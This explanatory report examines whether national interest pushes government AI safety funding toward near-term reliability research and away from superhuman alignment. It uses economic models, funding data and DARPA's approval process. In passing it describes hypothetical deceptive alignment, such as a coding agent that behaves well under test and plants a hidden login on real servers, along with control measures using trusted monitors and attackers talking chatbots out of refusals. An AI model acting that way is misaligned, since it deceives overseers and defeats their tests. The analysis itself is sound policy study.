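# Does national interest steer government AI safety funding toward near-term reliability and away from superhuman alignment?

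## Reliability research, superhuman alignment and government funders

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Companies and philanthropies fund much of it. Governments also fund it, usually citing defence, security or economic advantage. In a June 2026 executive order, the US president promised a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The head of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gave "technological and marketplace dominance" as the reason to develop reliable and trustworthy AI.

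Near-term reliability research and superhuman alignment compete for government AI safety funding. Reliability research tries to make present AI systems perform as specified despite errors, attacks or changed conditions. For example, it could address a drone's image classifier that stops recognising trucks in fog. Superhuman alignment tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals even when people cannot judge their outputs directly. For example, an AI research agent might produce a safety proof for a new reactor that is too long for any engineer to follow and in a form that no computer can check.

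One argument holds that national interest steers government money toward reliability and away from superhuman alignment. Its strongest form assumes that officials are competent, act in good faith and take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but must justify each grant by what their own country gets for it. If a military drone's classifier fails in fog, the country's own soldiers are in danger this year, and an engineer can demonstrate a fix by flying the drone again. If someone finds out how to align systems more capable than their overseers, every country benefits whether it paid or not, but the benefit comes later and nobody yet knows how to demonstrate it to an auditor. The officials therefore fund the classifier, and would fund more classifiers if their budget doubled. If the argument is right, the preference for reliability should be strongest among funders whose mandates tie them most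 closely to defence or trade, and the same money would go to different projects under another mandate.

A joint product is one activity that yields both a benefit its funder captures and a benefit shared with others. For example, an air force that pays for better tools to inspect neural networks, and lets the researchers publish them, gets safer aircraft and also gives the tools to everyone who works on alignment. A self-interested funder might therefore support superhuman alignment without intending to, so the argument that national interest steers funding away from it depends a good deal on how common joint products are.

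### What the researchers work on

Robustness means keeping intended performance under unusual inputs, such as fog, or deliberate attack, such as an enemy painting a pattern on truck roofs so that the classifier reports a bus. A claim of robustness against attackers means little without a stated threat model, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe as a specification of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a classifier that withstands painted patterns may still fail against an enemy who has a copy of the software.

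An operator explanation shows the person using a system why it gave a particular output. The drone's pilot might see a heat map over the camera image, brightest where the pixels contributed most to the label "truck". If the bright patch is on the road beside the vehicle, the pilot has a reason to distrust the label.

Testing measures what a system does. CAISI, the AI testing and standards centre at the US standards institute NIST, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and assess them afterwards, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Test results are often part of assurance, the evidence assembled to show the official who must approve a system that it is fit for a stated use.

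Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. Ordinary training from human feedback relies on people's ability to recognise a good answer, which they can often do even when they could not have written it. When they can no longer recognise one, they need help. The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei put forward in 2018. An AI system answers a question, and a second system, often a copy, attacks the answer. The first system defends its answer against each challenge, a human supervisor decides who won, and trainers use that verdict as the training signal. In the reactor case, the challenger might point to one faulty step on page 900, and the supervisor would then need to understand only that step. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that as models improve, it also becomes harder to tell whether supervision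 has removed the unwanted behaviour, and so harder to compare oversight methods. This makes progress harder to demonstrate to a funder who must report results at the end of a three-year grant.

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training or testing because people are watching, while it holds other goals. For example, a coding agent might write clean software whenever its surroundings look like a test, then leave itself a hidden login once it reaches a company's real servers. More tests of the same kind would only produce more good behaviour. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers therefore doubt that behavioural evidence alone can give the safety guarantees people will need.

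AI control addresses the same worry differently, by keeping a system within set bounds even if it is misaligned. For instance, developers might cut the coding agent off from the network and have a weaker, trusted model review every command. US defence documents use "AI control" more broadly, to mean AI that reliably carries out human intent, so the work they describe may not concern misaligned models.

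### Sorting projects by the failure they address

A single research topic can serve both near-term reliability and superhuman alignment. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour, is the clearest example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast older "explainable AI", which gave coarse pictures such as the pilot's heat map, with mechanistic interpretability, which seeks a fuller causal account of a model's internal workings. But even mechanistic interpretability can serve either purpose. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a network's intermediate computations. One team might use a probe to warn an operator when a camera image is unlike anything in the network's training data. Another might use one to find out whether a language model internally represents that it is being tested, as part of a search for hidden goals. The mathematics can be nearly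 identical, and a grant title such as "Interpretable representations in deep networks" would fit both projects.

The failure that a project aims to prevent is a better guide than its topic. A three-way test sorts these failures:

1. Does the failure occur in deployed systems now?
2. Does it grow with capability?
3. Does it arise only where people cannot judge the output?

Applied to three topics, the test gives results like these.

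| Topic | Occurs in deployed systems now | Grows with capability | Arises only where people cannot judge the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A classifier misses trucks in fog | Attackers talk a model out of its refusals, and the help they get becomes more dangerous as models learn more | A model that grades another model's research accepts arguments built to fool it, and no person can spot the trick |
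| Interpretability | A pilot trusts a wrong label for want of an explanation | Staff cannot tell why a long-running agent changed its plan | A hidden goal shapes work that no person can evaluate |
| Testing | Good scores on clear images hide errors in bad weather | Evaluators underestimate how far a model can help a novice do harm | Nobody can write an answer key |

Some failures get more than one "yes". Attackers already talk deployed chatbots out of their refusals, and the damage they can do grows with what the chatbot knows, so a count should record both answers. Because of the word "only" in the last question, a failure does not belong there if capable people with enough time could catch it by examining the output. Whether deceptive alignment belongs there depends on the case. An auditor who reads the coding agent's software line by line may well find the hidden login, so that case grows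 with capability but does not depend on work beyond human judgement. The same deception in the reactor proof would depend on such work.

How much superhuman alignment research governments fund depends largely on how the middle column is classified. The same list of grants includes a fair amount if the term covers every failure that grows with capability, but much less if it covers only failures beyond human judgement.

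Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the related habit of treating catastrophic risks from future systems as the real subject of AI safety and everything else as marginal. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think funders should then judge each effort on its merits. The three-way test is compatible with their view, because it sorts projects without ranking them. But their argument does imply that a government that spends mostly on present failures has made a mistake only if the neglected work would have prevented more harm, which has to be argued separately. Their wider definition also makes spending harder to classify. A study of biased hiring software addresses a present failure but may have nothing to do with making a system perform as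 specified, so a government can spend mostly on present failures without favoring reliability research.

### Four kinds of state buyer

"The government" is rarely one customer. The agencies that pay for this research answer to different people and have to show them different things.

A defence agency ultimately buys systems for its own forces, so it has to show that a commander can rely on them in a stated mission, against an enemy who will try to break them. It needs assurance most, and it finds research hard to justify if the results never reach the officials who approve systems for use.

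A standards body produces measurement methods and guidelines that companies adopt, mostly by choice. It succeeds if industry uses them, so it has an incentive to favour properties that many laboratories can measure with the same result. In slides NIST (2026) presented in March, CAISI's focus areas included AI adoption throughout the US economy, competition with China, and the secure deployment of American AI.

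Science councils fund academics, who propose their own topics and whose peers judge the proposals. The councils must show that they produce new knowledge and trained people. This leaves more room for speculative work than a weapons budget does, though science councils also appeal to national advantage. In *Super Intelligence*, the US National Science Foundation justifies its investments by "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness".

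AI security institutes are the newest type. They examine the most capable models and advise ministers on the dangers, so they must show that they can anticipate them. Their mandate is more forward-looking than the others, and the British institute runs a grant fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project. The American counterpart is a hybrid. CAISI tests frontier models, but it is part of a standards institute and is tasked with being industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and it has stopped publishing its research. The same article compares this with car safety, where the US regulator crash-tests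 cars with dummies, publishes the data and uses them to set national standards. Because CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders cannot easily tell which failures it looks for.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of government funding often conflate three complaints: that states spend too little on AI safety, that they fund the wrong parts of it, and that national interest is the cause.

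The gap between the American and British institutes is evidence about total funding, but it doesn't show how either institute divides its money. Measuring that division requires the state research portfolio, meaning the set of projects a government pays for and the amount spent on each. Funding is skewed if the portfolio's shares differ from a stated benchmark, which might be how companies divide their own safety research (counts of published papers can roughly indicate this) or the division that would prevent the most harm. A portfolio can be skewed relative to one benchmark and not the other, so a claim that funding "is skewed" is unclear unless it names the benchmark.

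A government can also give superhuman alignment a smaller share of its AI safety budget than another government does and still spend more on it. For example, a country that spends $100 million on AI safety and gives a tenth of it to superhuman alignment puts $10 million into that research, while a country that spends $10 million and gives half puts in only $5 million. Judging whether the research gets done therefore requires looking at the amounts as well as the shares.

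Even a well-measured skew toward reliability research would not show that national interest caused it. Grant reviewers generally favour results they can measure. Funders may also receive few good alignment proposals, perhaps because the researchers who could write them already work at companies, close to the most capable models. If philanthropies with no national mandate show the same skew as defence ministries, national interest is probably not the main cause. If agencies within one country differ in line with their mandates, the case for national interest is stronger, although mandates also affect who applies.

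### "Super intelligence" in American titles

Such comparisons have recently become harder to make from programme names. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Executive departments and agencies are now to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

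AI researchers had long used "super intelligence" differently. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls it "an existing term of art", and it usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order instead adopts the definition of AI already in US law, which covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition doesn't require surpassing human abilities, so the drone's classifier meets it regardless of how it performs in fog. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing statutes, contracts and grants keep their wording, but the firm expects new solicitations to adopt the term. The legal meaning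 may yet change, since the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it released for comment a draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI help. Evaluators measure uplift on existing systems, although the title of the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), might suggest a study of superhuman machines. Under the three-way test, uplift is a concern that grows with capability. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that predates the order by nine years, got its present title in the renaming and lists the institute's AI Risk Management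 Framework. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the 12 projects still had "AI" in their names. One deals with interfacial separations and another with reasoning about the subsurface.

Some people in Washington use the new phrase in something close to its old sense. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November 2026, Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* reserved "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and contrasted it with an umbrella term that also covers spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, whom Giella quotes, expects Congress to keep "SI" for models at or near that level. The same research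 could therefore appear as "AI" in a congressional budget and as "SI" in an agency's call for proposals. A search of American grant titles for "super intelligence" would show a sharp rise in late 2026, even if no agency had moved any money to superhuman alignment.

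## What a government counting only its own citizens should fund

An official who cares only about the country's own citizens may still find superhuman alignment research worth funding, because it could help keep those citizens alive. The argument from national interest predicts that such an official will give nearly all the money to reliability research, because foreigners share the benefits of superhuman alignment. Whether that prediction holds depends on how much citizens alone would gain from each kind of research for the money spent.

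### Public goods and joint products

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its provider cannot keep anyone out. A published method for aligning AI systems comes close to this. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why companies do too little research. First, results are uncertain, and nobody sells insurance against failure because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. Second, inventors cannot charge everyone who benefits, since using knowledge reveals at least part of it. Third, any charge shuts out people the knowledge could have helped at almost no cost.

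Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which serves only as an input to other research. He proposed that governments, or other bodies that ignore profit and loss, fund research until another dollar would do just as much good elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that public grants remain essential for exploratory AI safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others.

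Arrow's rule counts benefits to the whole of society. A government that counts only its own citizens has a version of the inventor's problem, because it cannot charge other countries for the safety it buys them. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out how such a buyer behaves when one activity yields joint products. In their model, each unit of the activity yields β units of a private output, which only the buyer enjoys, and γ units of a public output, which everyone enjoys. The buyer keeps buying until

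price of one unit = β × (value to the buyer of one unit of private output) + γ × (value to the buyer of one unit of public output).

This condition leaves out other people's benefit from the public output, so the buyer spends less than would be best for everyone combined. But if the private output is valuable enough to the buyer, as safer aircraft are to an air force, the buyer may still pay for much of the public output.

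### Where the last dollar does equal good

Now let a government divide a fixed budget B between reliability research, which gets r dollars, and superhuman alignment, which gets s dollars. Let G(r) be the defence and commercial gains that the country captures from reliability research, in dollars. Let p(s) be the probability of an AI catastrophe after the government has spent s on alignment, and let L be the loss to the country's own citizens if the catastrophe happens. The government's payoff is

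W = G(r) + L × [p(0) − p(s)], where r + s = B.

Moving one dollar from reliability to alignment gives up G′(r), the gain from the last dollar of reliability research. In return, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by −p′(s), which is worth L × [−p′(s)] to the citizens. The government should keep moving dollars while the second amount is larger. As it does so, the best remaining alignment projects get weaker and the reliability projects it gives up get more valuable, until

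G′(r) = −L × p′(s).

At that point, the last dollar spent in each field does equal good. In what follows, skew means a departure from this division. If even the first dollar of alignment research does less good at home than the last dollar of reliability research, no such point exists and alignment should get nothing.

The condition treats the benefits of reliability research as purely private and those of alignment research as purely public. If reliability research also affected catastrophe risk, the left-hand side would need another term, and if alignment research also produced commercial gains, so would the right.

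### An example with $100 million

Suppose the government is deciding where to put its last $100 million, and that reliability research would return $300 million at home through fewer lost drones and more exports of trustworthy software. The United States has about 330 million citizens, so if each life is worth $10 million, losing all of them would cost $3.3 quadrillion. Spending the $100 million on alignment would match the return from reliability research if it lowered the chance of losing everyone by about 9 in 100 million, which is $300 million divided by $3.3 quadrillion. That reduction in risk would be worth about 91 cents per citizen.

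The official value of a life is higher than $10 million. US agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current value, effective March 2026. Using this value instead of $10 million raises the loss to about $4.7 quadrillion and lowers the break-even point to 6.4 in 100 million.

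Other assumptions push the break-even point up. The table changes one of them at a time, using the official value of a life.

| Assumption | Fall in the probability of catastrophe needed to break even, per 100 million |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the research certainly works | 6.4 |
| The catastrophe kills five-ninths of Americans | 11.5 |
| The catastrophe kills one American in 1,000 | 6,400 |
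| The research has one chance in ten of working | 64 if it works |
| The research has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing half as much harm | 16 if it helps |
| The benefit comes ten years later, discounted at 7% a year | 12.6 |

The assumed severity of an AI catastrophe matters far more than the other assumptions here. For an official who thinks AI could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, but not most of them, alignment research would have to be a thousand times more effective before it became a better use of funding than reliability research.

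Funding alignment research could do harm because some of it also makes AI systems more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a fund for alignment research and finds that more money does not fix the race to build advanced AI if too much of the research speeds up capabilities.

Nobody has measured how much $100 million of alignment research lowers the risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. Both reductions are far larger than 6.4 in 100 million. But Gan based the scenarios on judgements about the risk, and computing power inside a leading company may achieve things that university grants cannot.

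Nobody can estimate probabilities to within a few parts in 100 million, so it is easier to work out how expensive alignment would have to be for reliability research to be the better buy. If the chance of losing everyone to AI is 1%, the $100 million has to remove about 1/156,000 of that risk for alignment to break even. Alignment is therefore the better choice unless removing the whole risk at that rate would cost more than about $16 trillion, which is over half of a year's US GDP. An official could believe that alignment is that expensive, or that no amount of money would achieve it. Without some such belief, indifference to foreigners is not enough to justify funding reliability research instead.

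### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion from actual proposals. They write partly for longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Longtermists often argue for preventing catastrophes because a huge number of future people might otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot use this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. They show that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis US agencies already apply to safety rules supports much more spending, even if future generations don't matter at all.

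Their package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Transportation Department then used, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Using today's figure of $14.2 million a life would double the total discounted benefit to about $1.3 trillion.

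Most of the money in the package goes to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. The package as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI component failed. On the same assumptions, with today's value of a life, the $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 8 in a million, which is less than 1% of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for the whole package. It would have to lower the probability by about 23 in a million to beat reliability research that returns three dollars for every dollar spent.

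Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also leaves out future generations and asks how much present consumption people should give up. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year even if the risk were only about 1%. Both studies weigh safety against consumption rather than against reliability research, so their percentages don't show how to divide a research budget. In both, however, small reductions in the risk are very valuable.

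The weakest step in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a vast set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which mostly restates the number. A better defence is that the measures would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points on their own figures, or 0.03 with today's value of a life. With the latter value, the measures would still be worth funding if the true reduction were a third of what they assume, but not if it were a tenth.

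Another objection is that health economists use much lower values. American researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000 for a year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has updated this threshold since the mid-1990s and that it has no particular moral significance. At $100,000 per year of life, they value the benefit at $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000 the benefit would be half that, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of the measures would still pass.

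*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. An official who doubts this can multiply the example's $16 trillion limit by the probability of harm. If that probability is one in ten, the limit falls to $1.6 trillion, which still leaves a strong case for the $100 million unless alignment is also very hard to achieve.

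A more practical objection is that cost-benefit tests persuade civil servants in routine decisions but rarely persuade voters or ministers. A government can still use the test to decide what to fund and then defend the spending on other grounds. But if ministers ignore the test entirely, the reason must be how governments make decisions.

### A programme that ought to win

Suppose a $100 million alignment programme would lower the chance of all Americans dying by 20 in 100 million, with the benefit spread evenly over the next 20 years. At the official value of a life, the programme would be worth about $940 million to US citizens. Reliability research would return $300 million, so an official who counts only citizens should choose alignment.

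Short budget horizons, low official estimates of the risk, results that no agency can take credit for, and free-riding could each reverse this choice. Only free-riding depends on the official's indifference to foreigners. The other three could also sway an official who cared about the whole world, and they would skew funding the same way in a science council as in a defence ministry.

### Short budget horizons

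A government that ignores everything after a four-year term counts only a fifth of the programme's benefit, about $190 million, and funds reliability research instead. If the danger lies entirely beyond the term, the government counts none of the benefit, however effective the programme is. Ordinary discounting reduces the benefit much less, to about $500 million at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that US agencies have to use. The formal discounting rules are therefore too weak to skew funding, so any skew from short horizons would have to come from elections and annual budgets.

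*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that cooperation on AI safety takes years or decades of commitment, while political systems operate on much shorter timescales. For example, a new administration dropped a 2023 US order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. A researcher whose project needs ten years has similar reason to doubt that the money will last.

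If short time horizons are the cause, governments would favour research that brings benefits soon, whatever its topic. They would also neglect reliability research that takes 15 years, such as a new way to prove that flight software is correct. Alignment research would get more funding if officials came to expect dangerous systems within their own term, because they would then count more of its benefits.

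### Low official estimates of the risk

If the programme removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists, officials who think the risk is a tenth as large as the example assumes will value the programme at only $94 million. Officials switch to reliability research once their estimate of the risk falls below about a third of the example's figure.

Published estimates vary by more than that. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 10% over the next century, while Jones uses 1% over roughly the next decade. The different periods explain part of the gap. An agency that counts only disasters that have already happened would use an estimate of zero.

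In Jones's model, low estimates of the risk or of research's effectiveness can justify spending nothing, rather than just spending less. Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending by what people would pay to escape the removable risk. Effectiveness is 5, because devoting a year's GDP to the problem removes half of the removable risk and the period lasts ten years. People would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the product is 3. If the product is below 1, people should spend nothing, because even the first dollar does more good as ordinary consumption. Assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% lowers the product to 0.3, and assuming research is five times less effective lowers it to 0.6.

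Agencies with low estimates would fund no superhuman alignment research until an official assessment raised the figure, and would start funding it soon afterwards. Until then, they would also neglect other protection against an AI catastrophe, such as plans for cutting power to a data centre. An agency that pays for such plans but not for alignment research probably has a reason other than a low estimate.

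### Results that no agency can claim

An agency can use a test flight to show that a drone's classifier works again, but it has no similar way to show that alignment research prevented a catastrophe. Suppose the agency's head counts only benefits that an auditor could trace to the agency's grants, and that a tenth of the alignment programme's benefit meets that test. The agency would then value the programme at $94 million, although it is worth $940 million to the country.

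Arrow saw a related difficulty in all public research funding: nobody can predict what research will yield. He suggested that governments estimate future returns from past ones and adjust their spending accordingly. This works reasonably well for crop breeding, where economists can count the extra maize, but not for averting a disaster that has never occurred. Arrow also cited the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments are biased against risky inventions, which would make alignment research even harder to fund. Shulman and Thornley think that politicians and regulators lack incentives to press for measures to prevent catastrophe, because few voters know about the risks.

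Agencies under pressure to show measurable progress would still fund some superhuman alignment research, but they would choose projects with countable results, such as papers, trained students and scores on a shared test. Open-ended theory would get little funding. A ten-year alignment project that could show progress every year would do fairly well with these agencies, but a government with a four-year horizon would reject it if the benefits came only at the end. This difference could help distinguish the effects of that pressure from those of a short horizon in real funding portfolios.

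### Free-riding on other states and on companies

The more others have already spent on alignment research, the less valuable the next project is. Suppose the programme's effect of 20 in 100 million is what the first $100 million spent anywhere in the world achieves, and that the effect of another $100 million halves with every $1 billion the world spends. If reliability research keeps returning three dollars for every dollar, the United States should stop funding alignment once world spending reaches about $1.6 billion, because another $100 million would then achieve only 6.4 in 100 million.

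Four more countries of the same size and wealth would not change this, because each would stop at the same world total. The five together would spend $1.6 billion. If they agreed to count the citizens of all five, they would continue until another $100 million achieved only 1.3 in 100 million, at a total of about $4 billion. Cornes and Sandler proposed the ratio of actual to best provision as an index of "easy riding", a term they prefer to "free riding" because most participants contribute something. In this example, the index is about 0.4.

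The national case for funding alignment research is weakest in small countries. In a country of 6 million people, about the size of Singapore, alignment research would have to cut risk by about 350 in 100 million to match a $300 million return from reliability research, and the programme can't achieve a reduction nearly that large. Reliability research might also return less there, which would narrow the gap. A coalition of countries can help. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a group of countries that split the cost.

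A government can free-ride only if others pay. If the world has spent less than $1.6 billion in the example, a selfish American government should keep paying. Free-riding can therefore explain why one country spends little while others spend a lot, but not why they all spend little, unless each wrongly expects the others to pay. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, though they rely on an estimate from 2020.

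Economists have used military alliances to test how much states free-ride. Olson and Zeckhauser, in *Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that NATO members would leave much of the spending to their allies. According to Cornes and Sandler, this fitted the 1960s well, when the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence that protected every member. From 1973, NATO planned to meet a conventional attack with conventional forces first, so European members needed forces of their own, which could also serve national purposes. Under the theory of joint products, members should then have become less inclined to cut their budgets when allies spent more, and might even have raised them. A test on nine members strongly supported this prediction. *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (1990) found a similar pattern before the First World War, when countries mostly treated their allies' military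 effort as a complement to their own, with some cases of free-riding.

These findings suggest that private benefits can offset much of the temptation to let others pay. *The Private Provision of International Impure Public Goods* models a civilian parallel, climate policy. In the model, cutting greenhouse gases also cleans the local air, and this domestic benefit improves the outcome of international negotiations. For superhuman alignment, the domestic benefit might be a pool of experts who can warn ministers about dangerous models.

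*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give rivals little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This gives a country less reason to keep its results secret, but no reason to pay for research that others would fund anyway. If countries reliably share results, a government may even be more inclined to wait for others to fund the work.

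Officials may also leave alignment to AI companies. In the example, $2 billion of company research would cut the programme's effect to 5 in 100 million, worth about $230 million, and the government would choose reliability. But this reasoning works only if the companies do enough of the right research and others can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them, and that extra testing can lose a company market share to less cautious competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats the danger one company's speed creates for everyone else as a cause of racing separate from impatience and the contest to arrive first.

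If governments free-ride, their spending on superhuman alignment should fall when other states or companies spend more, and small countries should spend the least relative to their size. A well-informed government that free-rides would keep funding alignment problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as checking a rival's model. If a government neglects those problems too, free-riding on companies doesn't explain its funding choices well.

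## How military requirements shape safety research

A defence ministry can end up funding almost no superhuman alignment research even if none of its officials intends to free-ride. Before troops use a new system, the research behind it has to satisfy several groups, who ask for things that alignment researchers find hard to supply. The best-documented case is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to do high-risk research for the US military. DARPA is part of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

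### From a safety question to an approved system

Suppose two researchers each bring DARPA a question. One asks how to keep a drone's truck classifier working in fog. The other asks how a general could tell whether an AI campaign planner is pursuing the general's goals when its plans are too complex for any staff officer to evaluate.

DARPA first looks for a military need. Its managers still judge ideas by a list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up as director in the 1970s, one of which is "Who cares?" Drone crews already need AI that works in fog. But if no command relies on a superhuman AI planner yet, no commander is asking for a way to check one. The Department of War wants "immediate, tangible results" from its six priority technologies, which include applied AI, according to its *Overview* (2026), a guide to its fiscal 2027 budget request.

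This obstacle may shrink. The department gives its staff commercial AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Its chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee in May that the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). Once some of those users depend on work they cannot check, the department will have a use for the second researcher's work.

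The programme manager also needs a way to measure success, and Heilmeier's list includes the question of what the "mid-term and final exams" will be. The classifier's final exam could be to fly it over 500 trucks in thick fog and count how many it finds. To test the planner, an examiner would have to know which plans really serve the general's goals, and nobody does. Researchers can instead study an easier case, in which novices take the general's place and experts mark the result. DARPA could fund that experiment, but it would test oversight of a planner that experts can still judge, and the method might fail when they can't.

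DARPA usually pays in stages. Its CLARA programme has a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Payments depend on demonstrations, reports and participation in events such as competitive hackathons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. A researcher improving a classifier that detects trucks in fog could report that it found 60% of them in spring and 75% in autumn, but a researcher developing a theory of how AI systems acquire hidden goals might have nothing to demonstrate until the theory is complete.

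DARPA does not equip troops, so the army, navy or air force has to adopt its research and pay for further development. The Defense Department reviews its research each year, partly to plan how each technology will reach the battlefield. The air force could install a fix for a drone's failures in fog as a software update on a drone it already owns, and test it at an existing range. There is no comparable vehicle or test range for a method of overseeing superhuman AI planners.

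Senior officials must then approve the system. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the annual defence policy law, describes the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. The head of research joins them for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. For the classifier, these officials can set a pass mark, such as finding 95% of trucks at a stated visibility. Nobody knows what pass mark would show that a planner has no hidden goals, because a deceptively aligned planner would do well on every test it recognised as a test.

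Congress has ordered the department to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems that serve only research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these rules may exempt some of the most powerful systems, which could have very few users. A system that helps a general plan, for example, might have 20 users. The department is also short of staff who could demand better evidence. Its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

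Even if none of these people is hostile to alignment research, very little of it may survive. Suppose each of the five stages (need, measurement, milestones, adoption and approval) passes eight in ten reliability proposals and five in ten alignment proposals. If DARPA starts with 100 of each, it ends up with about 33 reliability projects and three alignment projects. In practice the stages are not independent, since a good programme manager considers what the air force wants before writing the first call for proposals. Researchers who know this may never propose an alignment project.

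National interest explains only part of this filtering. DARPA asks about military need and adoption because it serves the armed forces. But a charity that wanted measurable results every 15 months would also reject theoretical work on hidden goals, and civil aviation regulators, too, require evidence before they approve anything.

### Reliability as a commander sees it

Military buyers can also disagree with safety researchers about what makes a system reliable. A January 2026 strategy (Department of War, 2026) described military adoption of AI as a race. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "imperfect alignment" is a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

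The next month, the department got into a contract dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

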